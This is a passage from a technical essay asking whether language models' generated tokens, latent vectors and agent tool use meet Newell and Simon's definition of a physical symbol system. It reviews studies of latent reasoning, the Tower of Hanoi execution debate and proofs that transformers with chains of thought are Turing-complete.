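and a last block turns the final state into probabilities. Because the middle block has the same weights each time, more loops mean more computation without a bigger model. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) notes that every loop still costs time. In one speech model, described in *Thinking in Depth, Speaking Directly* (2026), three of the 28 layers run four times instead of once, so a pass makes 37 layer calls.

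*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduces the model Ouro, treats the successive states as a latent chain of thought. This makes the network's own cycle resemble Soar's, in which fixed machinery repeatedly acts on changing contents. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converts an existing small open model, OLMo-2 1B, into a looped one by training it with a varying number of loops, so that the shared block learns to work at different depths.

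A looped model still writes text, so looping doesn't remove the written level, but it could shorten what the model needs to write. A model that computes 47 × 38 in its loops doesn't need to write the partial products 1,410 and 376, and someone who treated the text as the whole symbol system would find almost nothing in it.

### Why snapping to a vocabulary may help

The bottleneck also stops small errors in a calculation from spreading. When the code picks the most probable token, the next pass gets exactly the same input whether "376" had a probability of 0.90 or 0.97. A fed-back hidden state would carry the difference along.

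How much that matters depends on what the network does to small differences. As a simple model, let each pass add an error of size $\varepsilon$ and multiply the error it inherits by $g$. After $n$ passes the total is

$$e_n = \varepsilon\,\frac{g^n - 1}{g - 1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $g = 1.1$, the error after 50 passes is about 11.6, more than a thousand times what a single pass adds. With $g = 0.9$, the error never exceeds 0.1. Rounding to the nearest item of a fixed vocabulary resets the error to zero each time, provided the error is less than half the distance to the next item. Digital computers keep bits reliable on imperfect circuits this way, which is why the upper levels of Newell's stack could ignore small faults in the levels below.

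Sampling discrete tokens removes small errors, but an error too large to be removed this way produces a wrong token, and a written 367 looks as reliable as a written 376. A vector that held 376 with a trace of 367 would keep information that a later pass could use to revise the number.

Several results fit the idea that latent steps need some such anchor, though none tests it directly. Liu and colleagues rescued the larger model by pulling its vectors towards token vectors. Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, train a model to predict a small movement from one token's vector towards the next and keep it near the path that written reasoning would take. In their mathematics tests, such a model often reached correct answers in fewer steps than one that wrote everything out. But a vector that is unfamiliar to the model from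 the start is a different problem from an error that grows over many steps, and most of these chains are too short for errors to build up. They have about six vectors, whereas current models may write thousands of tokens.

The exception is Soft Latent Thinking, which ran for about 10,000 continuous steps on problems from the AIME, an American school maths competition, without its reasoning breaking down. This counts against any claim that long latent chains must drift. But each step is a mixture of vectors from a fixed set, weighted heavily toward a few of them, so the method may get some of the protection against drift that a vocabulary provides without choosing a single vector.

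### Shorter reasoning in 64 marks

If written reasoning is slow mainly because prose is wordy, a better set of tokens could fix that while still snapping each step to a discrete token. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) gives models 64 new tokens with no prior meaning. Each carries at most six bits, less than an ordinary token can. In the first stage of training, the model reads written reasoning and places new tokens after it, but the part that writes the answer has access only to the question and the new tokens, so anything useful in the prose has to pass through them. Later stages remove the prose and use reinforcement learning to improve the sequences of new tokens.

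With the method, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 92.6% using written reasoning and reinforcement learning. The method cut the average output, including the answer, from 1,671 tokens to 144. On harder AIME problems, it scored 24.4% compared with 25.6%, and the output shrank by a smaller proportion, from 9,343 tokens to 3,438.

The order of these new tokens matters, as the order of words does. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled them, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the score of the model before any extra training. Shuffling the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 11 points. The model therefore can't be using the new tokens merely as extra time to compute. The continuous vector also looks less essential, because most of the saving that motivated latent reasoning is available from discrete tokens, at least on problems of this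 difficulty.

### Do the latent steps do the work?

A model might also improve during latent training without using its latent vectors when it answers. Kshirsagar (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *The Weight of Silence* that this happened in a model that plays chess. Kshirsagar trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 to explain and choose moves, then replaced two of the five sections of its explanations with four latent vectors, following Coconut's method. Reinforcement learning then gave illegal moves the lowest score and otherwise rewarded good moves. On 100 fixed positions, the share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, compared with 52% for a version that reasoned in words.

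Kshirsagar then changed the contents of the four positions and measured the share of legal moves again. The fully trained model scored 58% this time instead of 61%, which he attributes to small numerical variations between runs.

| In the four positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| The same average vector every time | 48% | 58% |
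| Random vectors of a similar size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Random vectors worked as well as the real ones, so the model was not reading its board-specific results from the real vectors. A repeat with 1,000 positions on the final model gave similar results, though this time removing the vectors caused a small but reliable drop in performance. Kshirsagar concludes that latent training mainly changed the network's weights and that the vectors did not serve as a scratchpad.

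That conclusion is convincing for this model but hard to extend. At every stage the model matched a chess engine's preferred move only 9% or 10% of the time, about as often as random legal moves would. Choosing a legal move may not need several steps of reasoning, so the model may have had little to store in a scratchpad. On GSM8k, where intermediate results matter, Coconut's real vectors beat pause markers by ten points. Researchers have also tested written reasoning by replacing it with filler, so a negative result for vectors doesn't by itself favour text.

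Another reply is that a chain of vectors is harder for people and programs to evaluate than written reasoning. In *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) had a Coconut model make 32 varied attempts at each GSM8k problem. At least one attempt was correct for 44.4% of problems, compared with 31.1% for a single attempt. They then trained scoring models to pick out the correct attempts, which works well for written reasoning. The best scorer raised accuracy to only 33.4%, because the vectors from right and wrong reasoning were too similar. They also had to build the scorers from the Coconut model itself, since only the model that produced such vectors can interpret them.

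### If latent reasoning catches up

Latent reasoning has not yet caught up with written reasoning. Its gains over written steps appear on small models, on search puzzles, on selected problem sets or after many attempts, and models usually learn to produce the vectors from existing written reasoning. Suleymanzade and colleagues say that latent methods "have not yet been widely adopted", in part because they are hard to train. None of these papers identifies a widely deployed model that reasons this way, but companies disclose little about the design of their closed models, so outsiders can't rule it out.

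If vectors matched text on every task, the classical view of generated text would be much less interesting. It might still describe models that write out their steps, but text would be one format among several, and an explanation of the models' reasoning would have to rest on what text and vectors share. Newell and Simon's hypothesis could still hold, because it requires a symbol system but does not require that system to be written. The vectors might contain symbol structures like those McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-OSS. MUX is the strongest candidate, since it trains each vector to determine a sequence of tokens. Nobody has shown that Coconut's vectors do this.

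A vector could also meet some of the formal requirements for a symbol system. Coconut's vectors persist in the context, and later steps depend on them, so they are at least stable. Identity is harder to establish, because two vectors that both encode 376 will rarely be equal. Only an experiment can show whether the network treats them as the same symbol.

Newell and Simon's definition requires only that the system itself have access to what its symbols designate, so such vectors can still qualify as symbols even though no other model can interpret them. But this does affect whether reasoning forms a level of its own. A different model can continue a half-written chain of thought but not a half-finished latent chain, just as one chip cannot continue from a partial result in another chip's circuits.

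Ramji and colleagues' 64 tokens are the opposite case. They are discrete, repeatable and sensitive to order, but no dictionary gives their meaning, and another model would need training to use them. Whether a token is a symbol is therefore a separate question from whether it is a word. To call these tokens symbols in Newell and Simon's sense, someone would have to show what, if anything, each one gives the model access to.

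## Do generated tokens designate and interpret?

Newell and Simon define designation and interpretation by what a machine can do with an expression, not by what a reader understands by it. An expression designates something if the machine can use the expression to access that thing, and the machine interprets an expression if it carries out the process the expression designates. Most tokens, unlike the 64 new marks that Ramji and colleagues gave their models, have meanings that people can look up, but this doesn't show that they meet either test. The results may therefore differ between a bare model, which only reads and extends its token stream, and an agent with tools and files.

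### What a token gives access to

Suppose a model has written "Let x be 376" and is about to compute x + 1,410. If someone changes the 376 to 367 at that point, the model will get a different total if it relies on the definition. The x is unchanged, but what the model does with it depends on an expression elsewhere in the text. This resembles the list processing that Newell and Simon took as their model of designation, where an entry in one list leads to another list. Phrases such as "the second product" can work the same way. So a bare model can designate parts of its own token stream.

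Objects outside the stream are harder to designate. If the text mentions a file called "budget.txt", the name affects what a bare model writes next, and the model may go on to describe a budget. But editing or deleting the file doesn't change the model's text, because the text depends on the name and nothing connects the name to the file.

An agent can put the same name in a tool call that replaces one line of the file. The scaffold passes the call on, the operating system looks up the name, and the file changes. If the agent then reads the file, its later text depends on what the file contains. The name now lets the agent both change the file and behave in ways that depend on it, and either would have been enough to meet the definition. A misspelled name such as "budgt.txt" steers the continuation of prose about as well as the correct spelling does, but in a tool call it opens no file and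 the agent gets an error message.

The operating system does the designating here and the model only supplies a string, but the same is true of a Python program, whose text opens no files until something runs it. The whole system has the access, so it matters a lot where we draw the boundary of the agent.

### Reference without access

A word such as "Paris" is a less clear case than a file name. Events in Paris today don't change what a bare model writes, but the model writes what it does about Paris because people who knew the city wrote about it. Philosophers disagree about whether that kind of history is enough for a model's words to refer to things.

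Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with Luke, a logic student who sends the same sentence as a text message. Gödel proved it, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants' marks are not about anybody. They argue that Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. On their account, it would do so even if Luke had read only that one false sentence, so that what he believes about "Peano" fits Gödel better.

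Mandelkern and Linzen draw on externalism, a view about reference that they take from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. A speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches with the word "beech", because the word has a history and because speakers defer to people who can tell the trees apart. The words in a model's training text have histories too. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the argument that a model's words can't refer because the model receives only the forms of words, and form alone can't fix what a word refers to. The histories may be enough to fix reference even if the model has no access to them.

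They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to the speech community, which might require an intention, however implicit, to use words as the community does. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also appeal to history, arguing that some models trained only on text have internal representations that refer to the world through historical and causal relations. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they distinguish five ways of grounding a system's internal representations, or connecting them to something beyond themselves, and treat reference to the world as the central one. They decline to say whether the text-only models understand language, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what value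 such grounding has if it isn't evidence of understanding.

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument about reference is of little use in applying the 1976 definition, which requires access, because reference is neither necessary nor sufficient for access. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano but gives Luke no way to affect him or find out anything about him. An agent, however, can make up the file name "tmp_8f3a", which no community has ever used, and open the file with it. So if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a bare model's "Peano" may refer without designating. A defender could reply that the model's behaviour does depend on Peano, by way of books and training. But Newell and Simon mean access obtained through the expression, and the model's behaviour already depended on Peano before it wrote the name.

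Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. They expect most people would accept that his words refer. But Izzy is more like an agent than a bare model, because he can change his situation by writing, for example if somebody reads "Get me out of here!" and opens the door.

### Following a written procedure

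In easy cases, models plainly interpret. "Answer in French" designates a process, and a model given that instruction carries it out. Interpreting a stored program is harder because it requires a long series of exact steps, each of which depends on earlier results.

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test. A stack of disks, largest at the bottom, sits on one of three pegs, and the player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. The standard procedure for $n$ disks is to move the top $n-1$ disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the $n-1$ disks on top of it. Both moves of $n-1$ disks use the same procedure. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so three disks take seven.

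In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to models that write a long chain of thought before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to list every move, and a program checked each one. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around eight disks.

The researchers then added the standard procedure to the prompt as pseudocode, a program written in semi-formal English. The models failed at about the same point as before. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, since carrying out a known procedure should take much less computation than discovering one. But the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise whose solution the models had very likely seen in training, so the pseudocode may have given them no new information. In that case the experiment is weak evidence about whether models can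 use an algorithm they are given, but it does suggest that they could not reliably execute one they already knew.

In response to that criticism, the researchers repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle, in which a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones must change places, and got the same result. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model following the pseudocode for the checkers would still have had to do most of the problem solving. The pseudocode describes a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, and it calls a function for testing moves without defining it.

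### Too long to write out?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. The most obvious complaint concerned another puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. They removed those cases, but pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

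Lawsen argued that the Tower of Hanoi lists were too long and that models cut them short. In one output, the stated reason for stopping was to avoid a long answer. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move and the places where Shojaee and colleagues found the first wrong move.

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Tokens needed for the list | First wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
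| 5 | 31 | 310 | Almost none; accuracy near perfect |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Around move 40 or 50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Before move 50 in some cases |

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, enough for even the 12-disk list if the chain of thought isn't counted. The errors also came long before a model could have reached that limit.

A better explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, it gets all of $T$ tokens right with probability $p^T$. Lawsen calculates that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token would write 10,000 tokens without a mistake only about 37% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, and on the same assumption its accuracy per move was

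$$0.182^{1/255} \approx 0.993$$

or about seven mistakes in a thousand moves. Seen this way, the model was executing the procedure, but far less reliably than any processor does. The assumption is too simple, however. With a constant rate of error the number of disks should not affect where the first mistake falls, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve.

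Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided long outputs by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model's success still fell off at around eight disks, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled with as few as four disks, and in most trials made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

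Gemini did much better on the river crossing once the researchers had removed the impossible cases. It reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. An easy routine solves that puzzle. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and these two crossings repeat until everyone is across. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where no such routine works. It could evidently repeat a short loop many times, but it was worse at a procedure whose next step depends on the current position within nested, smaller versions of the same problem.

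All of these models came out in the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well manage more disks. But whatever the number of disks, correct moves don't show whether a model is executing the procedure in its prompt or recalling a familiar list. A test could distinguish the two by using a procedure whose result differs from the expected one, such as the star-and-stroke rules for dividing by five, given in the wrong order. For eleven strokes, a model that follows the rules as written should answer 0 remainder 11, while one that only recognises a division problem should answer 2 remainder 1.

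Lawsen also asked for a program instead of a list, specifically a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote correct functions in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list has 32,767 moves. Lawsen had the budget for only a few trials, but the result is believable because the function is only a few lines long. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs probably appear in the training data, and that a model's use of tools is not evidence about its own ability to reason.

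In Newell and Simon's terms, the Lua experiment separates designation from interpretation, two abilities that a stored-program computer always has together. The model alone can write an expression that designates a process, but it can't reliably carry that process out. With a Lua interpreter, the agent can do both, and it makes the 32,767th move as accurately as the first.

### Naming, changing and keeping expressions

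Newell and Simon's five further requirements concern how freely a system can name, create, alter and store its expressions. The first is that a symbol can designate any expression at all. Models pick up new names easily. As Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues noted in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), large language models could already conjugate and use an invented verb after reading its definition. Changing what an old name means is harder, because training has shaped each token's vector through every use the model has seen. A model told that "five" now means 6 has to work against all of those uses. A Python interpreter has no learned associations with the name, so after the line "five = 6" it evaluates "five + 1" as 7 every time.

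The second requirement is that every process the machine can carry out has an expression that designates it. A computer meets this requirement because each basic instruction has a code. But no phrase makes a language model run only its tenth layer, or repeat whatever process made "40" a likely starting point in a search for two numbers that add up to 85. One could instead count only processes at the level of text, such as translating, adding and summarising, all of which a user can request by name. That would require a list of those processes, and, as Millidge observed, nobody has one. An agent comes closer to meeting the requirement because the model can call its tools by name, although it may not be able to call the scaffold's own routines, such as the one that condenses old text.

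Newell and Simon noted that theorists once competed to make a Turing machine's control unit as small as possible while keeping it universal. As far as they knew, nobody had thought of storing most of a system's knowledge there. A language model is unusual because its weights, which play the part of the control unit, hold most of its knowledge, and no written expression can address or change them.

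The third requirement has two parts, creating expressions and modifying them. A model can in principle create any expression, because the softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, though the code that selects tokens often discards the least likely ones. A bare model can't modify an expression, because its corrections leave the old text in place. A bookkeeper with a bound ledger has the same problem and corrects a mistake by adding an entry that cancels it, which works as long as everyone who reads the ledger counts both entries. Similarly, when a model writes "376, not 367", the correction works only if later passes use 376, and nothing in the stream guarantees that they will. An agent can overwrite a file, but if it read the file first, the old version is still in its token stream.

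Expressions must also be stable. Tokens in the context window are stable because no later step can alter them. When the text outgrows the window, the surrounding software has to drop or condense some of it. Suppose it drops the line "Let x be 376". Later text still uses x, but the window no longer contains its value. A conventional program that looked up a missing variable would stop with an error, whereas a model is likely to write a plausible number and continue. Condensing can cause a less obvious error, such as changing 376 to "about 400". Strictly, neither dropping nor condensing breaks the stability rule, because Newell and Simon allow explicit deletion. But the code that deletes the line does not check whether anything else still depends on it. An agent can guard against this by saving the value to a file.

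Finally, the system must have room for an essentially unbounded number of expressions. A fixed-size context window doesn't meet this requirement, but an agent's disk does, about as well as any real computer. The agent can still read only what fits in its context window at one time, so it has to find the right file before it can use the expressions in it. Finding the file again depends on designation, through file names, search terms and notes about where things are.

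### Whether chance matters

The definition of a symbol system does not rule out random sampling. Newell and Simon described formal logic as "permissive" because its rules determine which lines may come next in a proof, but not which one to write. A program that uses a random number generator is still a program, and ACT-R uses noise when it retrieves facts.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random token selection explains why models fail to carry out procedures. They set DeepSeek-R1's temperature, a number that controls how random the selection is, to zero, so that the code always took the most probable token. The model still failed completely on the Tower of Hanoi, at eight disks instead of nine. Its mistakes therefore came mostly from the probabilities that the network computed rather than from chance.

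Sampling makes interpretation a matter of degree. Given the same prompt each time, DeepSeek-R1 produced the right eight-disk list in fewer than one attempt in five, and the definition sets no minimum success rate for a system that "can" carry out a process. Newell accepted that real levels have faults, but he had in mind computers whose faults are rare enough for programmers to ignore.

### A looser definition of a symbol

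Paul Rosenbloom, one of the creators of Soar, proposes redefining a symbol as an atom, which has no smaller symbols as parts and is distinct from other atoms (*Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, 2023). Designation, interpretation, and the ability to combine with other symbols become optional. A symbol may also carry a number that influences how the system processes it, as a chunk in ACT-R carries an activation. Rosenbloom calls a system with such symbols hybrid, and he hypothesizes that hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action.

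He had two reasons for the change. First, networks now do many tasks better than purely symbolic programs, so the record of those programs is no longer good evidence that symbols are sufficient. A universal machine could still imitate a network, but perhaps too slowly for a mind that needs symbolic and numerical processing on the same time scale. Second, the success of networks casts doubt on the claim that symbols are necessary. Rosenbloom responds by counting networks as hybrid symbol systems. In a simple network that maps one word to another, he treats each input node as a symbol with its activation attached, and each internal node as designating the process of adding up its inputs and transforming the total.

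Under this definition every token is a symbol, including fragments like "appiness" and Ramji and colleagues' 64 marks. The network is a symbol system too, so it no longer makes sense to ask which of the two levels has the symbols, and that is a serious drawback. The cells of a weather simulation also seem to qualify as readily as a network's nodes, since they are distinct from one another and carry numbers that affect the processing. Rosenbloom does not claim that every hybrid system can become intelligent, but nearly any numerical program meets his condition, so the claim that intelligence requires it will be hard to refute. He recognises that his approach avoids the question of whether networks have symbols in the traditional sense, which he thinks nobody can settle without further evidence.

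### Judging symbols by behaviour

By contrast, Santoro and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, treat meaning as essential to symbols. They follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a symbol is something that has meaning for someone purely by agreement. Nothing about a flag's cotton or ink makes it stand for one country rather than another. On this view, a machine uses symbols to the extent that it behaves as if it understood that meanings are conventions. It should be able to learn conventions, invent new ones, fit them into a wider system of meanings, change them on purpose, and use and explain the meaning behind its own reasoning. A machine can have each of these abilities to a greater or lesser degree.

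In 2021 they judged that language models were good at learning conventions and poor at the rest. Models could sometimes correct their own output, but only when designers had arranged for it to be fed back suitably. That part of the judgment is out of date, since many current models write out their working and revise it. Their proposed signs of invention remain a useful standard. For example, a model might coin a term partway through an explanation to make it clearer, or a team of agents might develop a vocabulary that hides their plans from an opponent. Ramji and colleagues' 64 marks acquired uses that no person had assigned, which is a step toward meeting this standard. But those uses came from training, and the model did not introduce them to serve a purpose of its own.

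Santoro and colleagues also deny that symbols have to be discrete. Tone of voice, for example, varies continuously, and a slight change can make a word sarcastic. By their standard, the vectors that Coconut feeds back into its network could be symbols even though they aren't in any vocabulary. They would want to see the model use the same kind of vector for the same thing from one problem to the next, and change that use when it had a reason to.

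## What proofs of Turing-completeness show about generated text

Santoro and colleagues would judge a model's symbols by how the model uses them. Since 2019, several other groups have published proofs that language models can act as universal machines by reading their own output. The proofs rest on different assumptions, and most concern networks that nobody has trained. They might seem to establish that a model's text is a symbol system, because Newell and Simon regarded a physical symbol system as an instance of a universal machine.

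### Turing machines and the limits of one forward pass

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each of which holds one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The machine is in one of a limited number of states. Its rules use the current state and the symbol under the head to determine the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. For example, a machine can add one to a binary number by starting at the right-hand end. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or an empty cell, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

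According to the Church-Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure. A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every function that a Turing machine can compute, some system in the class computes it for inputs of any length. A single Turing machine can be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other Turing machine from a description of that machine on its tape.

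A single forward pass isn't Turing-complete, because a network has a fixed number of layers while a Turing machine may need any number of steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when each gate tests whether enough of its inputs are on. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that many problems with efficient step-by-step solutions lie outside TC⁰.

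A chain of thought removes the limit on the number of steps. The network can carry out one step of the machine in each pass and record it as a token. For 1011, the record would be "write 0, move left; write 0, move left; write 1, stop". The original 1011 stays in the token stream, so before each step the network has to work out from the record where the head is and what the machine last wrote there. As in the bookkeeper's bound ledger, the latest entry for a cell is the one that counts.

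### What the proofs assume

In 2019 Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate any Turing machine. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, list the assumptions behind this proof and many later ones. The 2019 proof assumes that the network calculates with exact numbers, however many digits they need, and that every pass has access to the whole input and everything generated so far. It also uses hardmax attention, in which each position receives information only from the highest-scoring position, or an equal mixture if several tie. Softmax attention instead gives each position a weighted mixture of all earlier positions.

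Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) needed only numbers whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Twenty bits are enough to number a million positions, but Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, point out that rounding can break such constructions at short context lengths, even with 32-bit numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal also kept hardmax attention and a context that grows with every step.

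Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, fixed both the precision and the number of weights, so that only the context window has to grow. They proved that it must grow with the memory a problem needs, not with the time. For example, solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, but a list of 20 entries, giving the peg for each disk, describes any position. A short window is enough because the network keeps recopying the tape. Each pass processes the oldest token in the window and adds an updated copy as the newest, and the old version then drops out of the window. This makes the chain of thought longer, since the number of tokens grows with the machine's steps multiplied by its memory.

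Li and Wang still used hardmax. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, were the first to prove the result for softmax attention with a chain of thought. One difficulty is that softmax spreads its weight over a long context. If one token has a score of 2 and 999 others have a score of 0, the first gets a share of

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 999} \approx 0.7\%$$

Jiang and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by the logarithm of the context's length. In this example the share becomes $1000^2 / (1000^2 + 999)$, or about 99.9%. They also replace the Turing machine with a counter machine, whose memory is a few whole numbers that it can change by fixed amounts and compare with zero. Softmax attention suits counting because an even mixture over earlier tokens gives the fraction of them that are of a given kind. To handle inputs of every form, the network also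 needs information about the distances between tokens. Without it, the simpler version of their construction can't even recognise palindromes. Brösamle and Eckstein note the serious drawback that the number of tokens grows exponentially with the number of steps the machine takes.

Their own construction, which combines softmax attention with rounded numbers, comes closest to the models in use. They calculate that a common 16-bit format would suffice for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, but the network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. They also analyse summarised reasoning, in which the model writes some working, condenses it and continues from the summary alone. The context then needs to grow only with the memory the computation requires, as in Li and Wang's proof.

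| Proof | Attention | Precision | Network size | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hardmax | Unlimited | Fixed | Grows with the steps |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hardmax | Grows with the logarithm of the steps | Fixed | Grows with the steps |
| Li and Wang | Hardmax | Fixed | Fixed | Grows with the memory |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Grows in proportion to the steps | Fixed | Grows exponentially with the steps |
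| Brösamle and Eckstein, full reasoning | Softmax | Grows extremely slowly | Grows with the logarithm of the steps | Grows with the steps |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summarised reasoning | Softmax | Grows extremely slowly | Grows with the logarithm of the memory | Grows with the memory |

The four proofs from Merrill and Sabharwal onwards are about chains of thought, and the three most recent assume that the model always outputs the highest-scoring token.

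Brösamle and Eckstein tested their theory by training small networks to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Networks that summarised their work reliably solved very hard puzzles, while networks of the same size that kept all of it failed once the context passed a certain length. Making these networks larger helped, as the new theorem suggests. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem suggests increasing the precision, but doubling it from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

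### One model or a family of models

In every proof in the table, something grows with the problem. Cui and colleagues argue that such proofs therefore describe a family of models instead of a single one. Engineers can design a circuit that adds 8-bit numbers, another for 16-bit numbers, and so on without end, but this does not make any of the circuits a general-purpose computer. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) supports their argument by proving that a single transformer of finite precision is not Turing-complete for inputs of unbounded length, even with a chain of thought.

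A deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision, so what it can compute on long inputs depends on how the surrounding software handles text that outgrows the window. Cui and colleagues compared several methods. If the software condenses old text into a summary of limited length, the system has a fixed amount of memory, so it can't check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical or add arbitrarily long binary numbers. If the software moves the window along the text and places each new token at the far end, the system can use memory in proportion to the length of the input. Software that lets the model run Python programs makes the system Turing-complete regardless of the model.

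No laptop is a universal computer by this standard either, but people call laptops universal because their owners can add storage without redesigning the processor. An agent that saves files is universal in the same sense. Li and Wang's network comes close, because lengthening its window requires changing only its position encoding, by a known formula. A model whose software condenses its text does not come close, because a longer chain of thought gives it more time but no more memory.

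### A string that turns like a wheel

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, changed where the output of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro goes, without enlarging the model or changing its weights. They relied on a type of rewriting system that the logician Hao Wang studied in 1963.

A Lag system has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it reads the first few symbols, finds the rule that matches them, adds that rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. The simplest example has a rule $x \rightarrow x$ for every symbol $x$, so each symbol goes straight to the back:

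$$abc \Rightarrow bca \Rightarrow cab \Rightarrow abc$$

The string turns like a wheel, and a system that can read only the front eventually sees every symbol.

To imitate a Turing machine, the system also needs something that acts as the head and moves in both directions. Schuurmans and colleagues use rules that read two symbols, and they attach a marker to one symbol to show where the head is. Suppose the marker, written as a hat, is on $c$. If neither of the first two symbols has the marker, the first goes to the back unchanged. If the second has it, the first goes to the back with a marker of its own. If the first has it, that symbol goes to the back without it. Four steps then move the marker one place to the left:

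$$ab\hat{c}d \Rightarrow b\hat{c}da \Rightarrow \hat{c}da\hat{b} \Rightarrow da\hat{b}c \Rightarrow a\hat{b}cd$$

Moving right is much harder, because a symbol moving to the back can be affected by the symbol after it but not by the one before it. The marker has to travel almost all the way round the wheel, while other markers keep track of where it started and when to stop. With $n$ symbols in the string, a Turing machine's step to the left takes $2n$ steps of the Lag system, and a step to the right takes $n(n-1)^2 + 3n$. For a string of 10 symbols, a step to the left takes 20 steps and a step to the right takes 840. For 100 symbols, they take 200 and 980,400.

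All these rules delete one symbol and add one, so the string never gets longer. A Turing machine may need more tape than its input fills, so a few rules must output two symbols. Without them, the system can compute only what a Turing machine can compute within the length of its input.

### Gemini and the 2,027 rules

Schuurmans and colleagues applied this method to a small universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols. The result is a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and only 16 of the rules output two symbols. Each symbol encodes the contents of one tape cell, the machine's state if the head is there, and a marker if one is needed.

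Their prompt to Gemini contained the whole rule set, with a pair of tokens standing for each symbol. Ordinary code added the two symbols at the front of the string to the prompt, called the model, placed its output at the end of the string and moved along by one symbol. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seeds, so the same prompt should always give the same output. After some experimentation, they found a prompt with which Gemini gave the right output for all 2,027 pairs. The system needs only these pairs, so checking them all amounts to a proof, provided the model always repeats its answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model now, but the same argument would work for a newer one.

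People don't normally use a language model this way. The network has seen only two symbols of the string, and the new token goes at the far end, so it doesn't continue the text the network has just read.

Schuurmans and colleagues call the model "unaided" because earlier work had relied on an external memory and on programs that interpreted the model's output. But their code still stores the string, moves the window and supplies the prompt at every step. Gemini finds one entry in a list it is given. An ordinary lookup table with the same 2,027 entries, running in the same loop, would also be universal. Cui and colleagues also attribute much of a system's power to the software that manages the context.

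### A rule for every context

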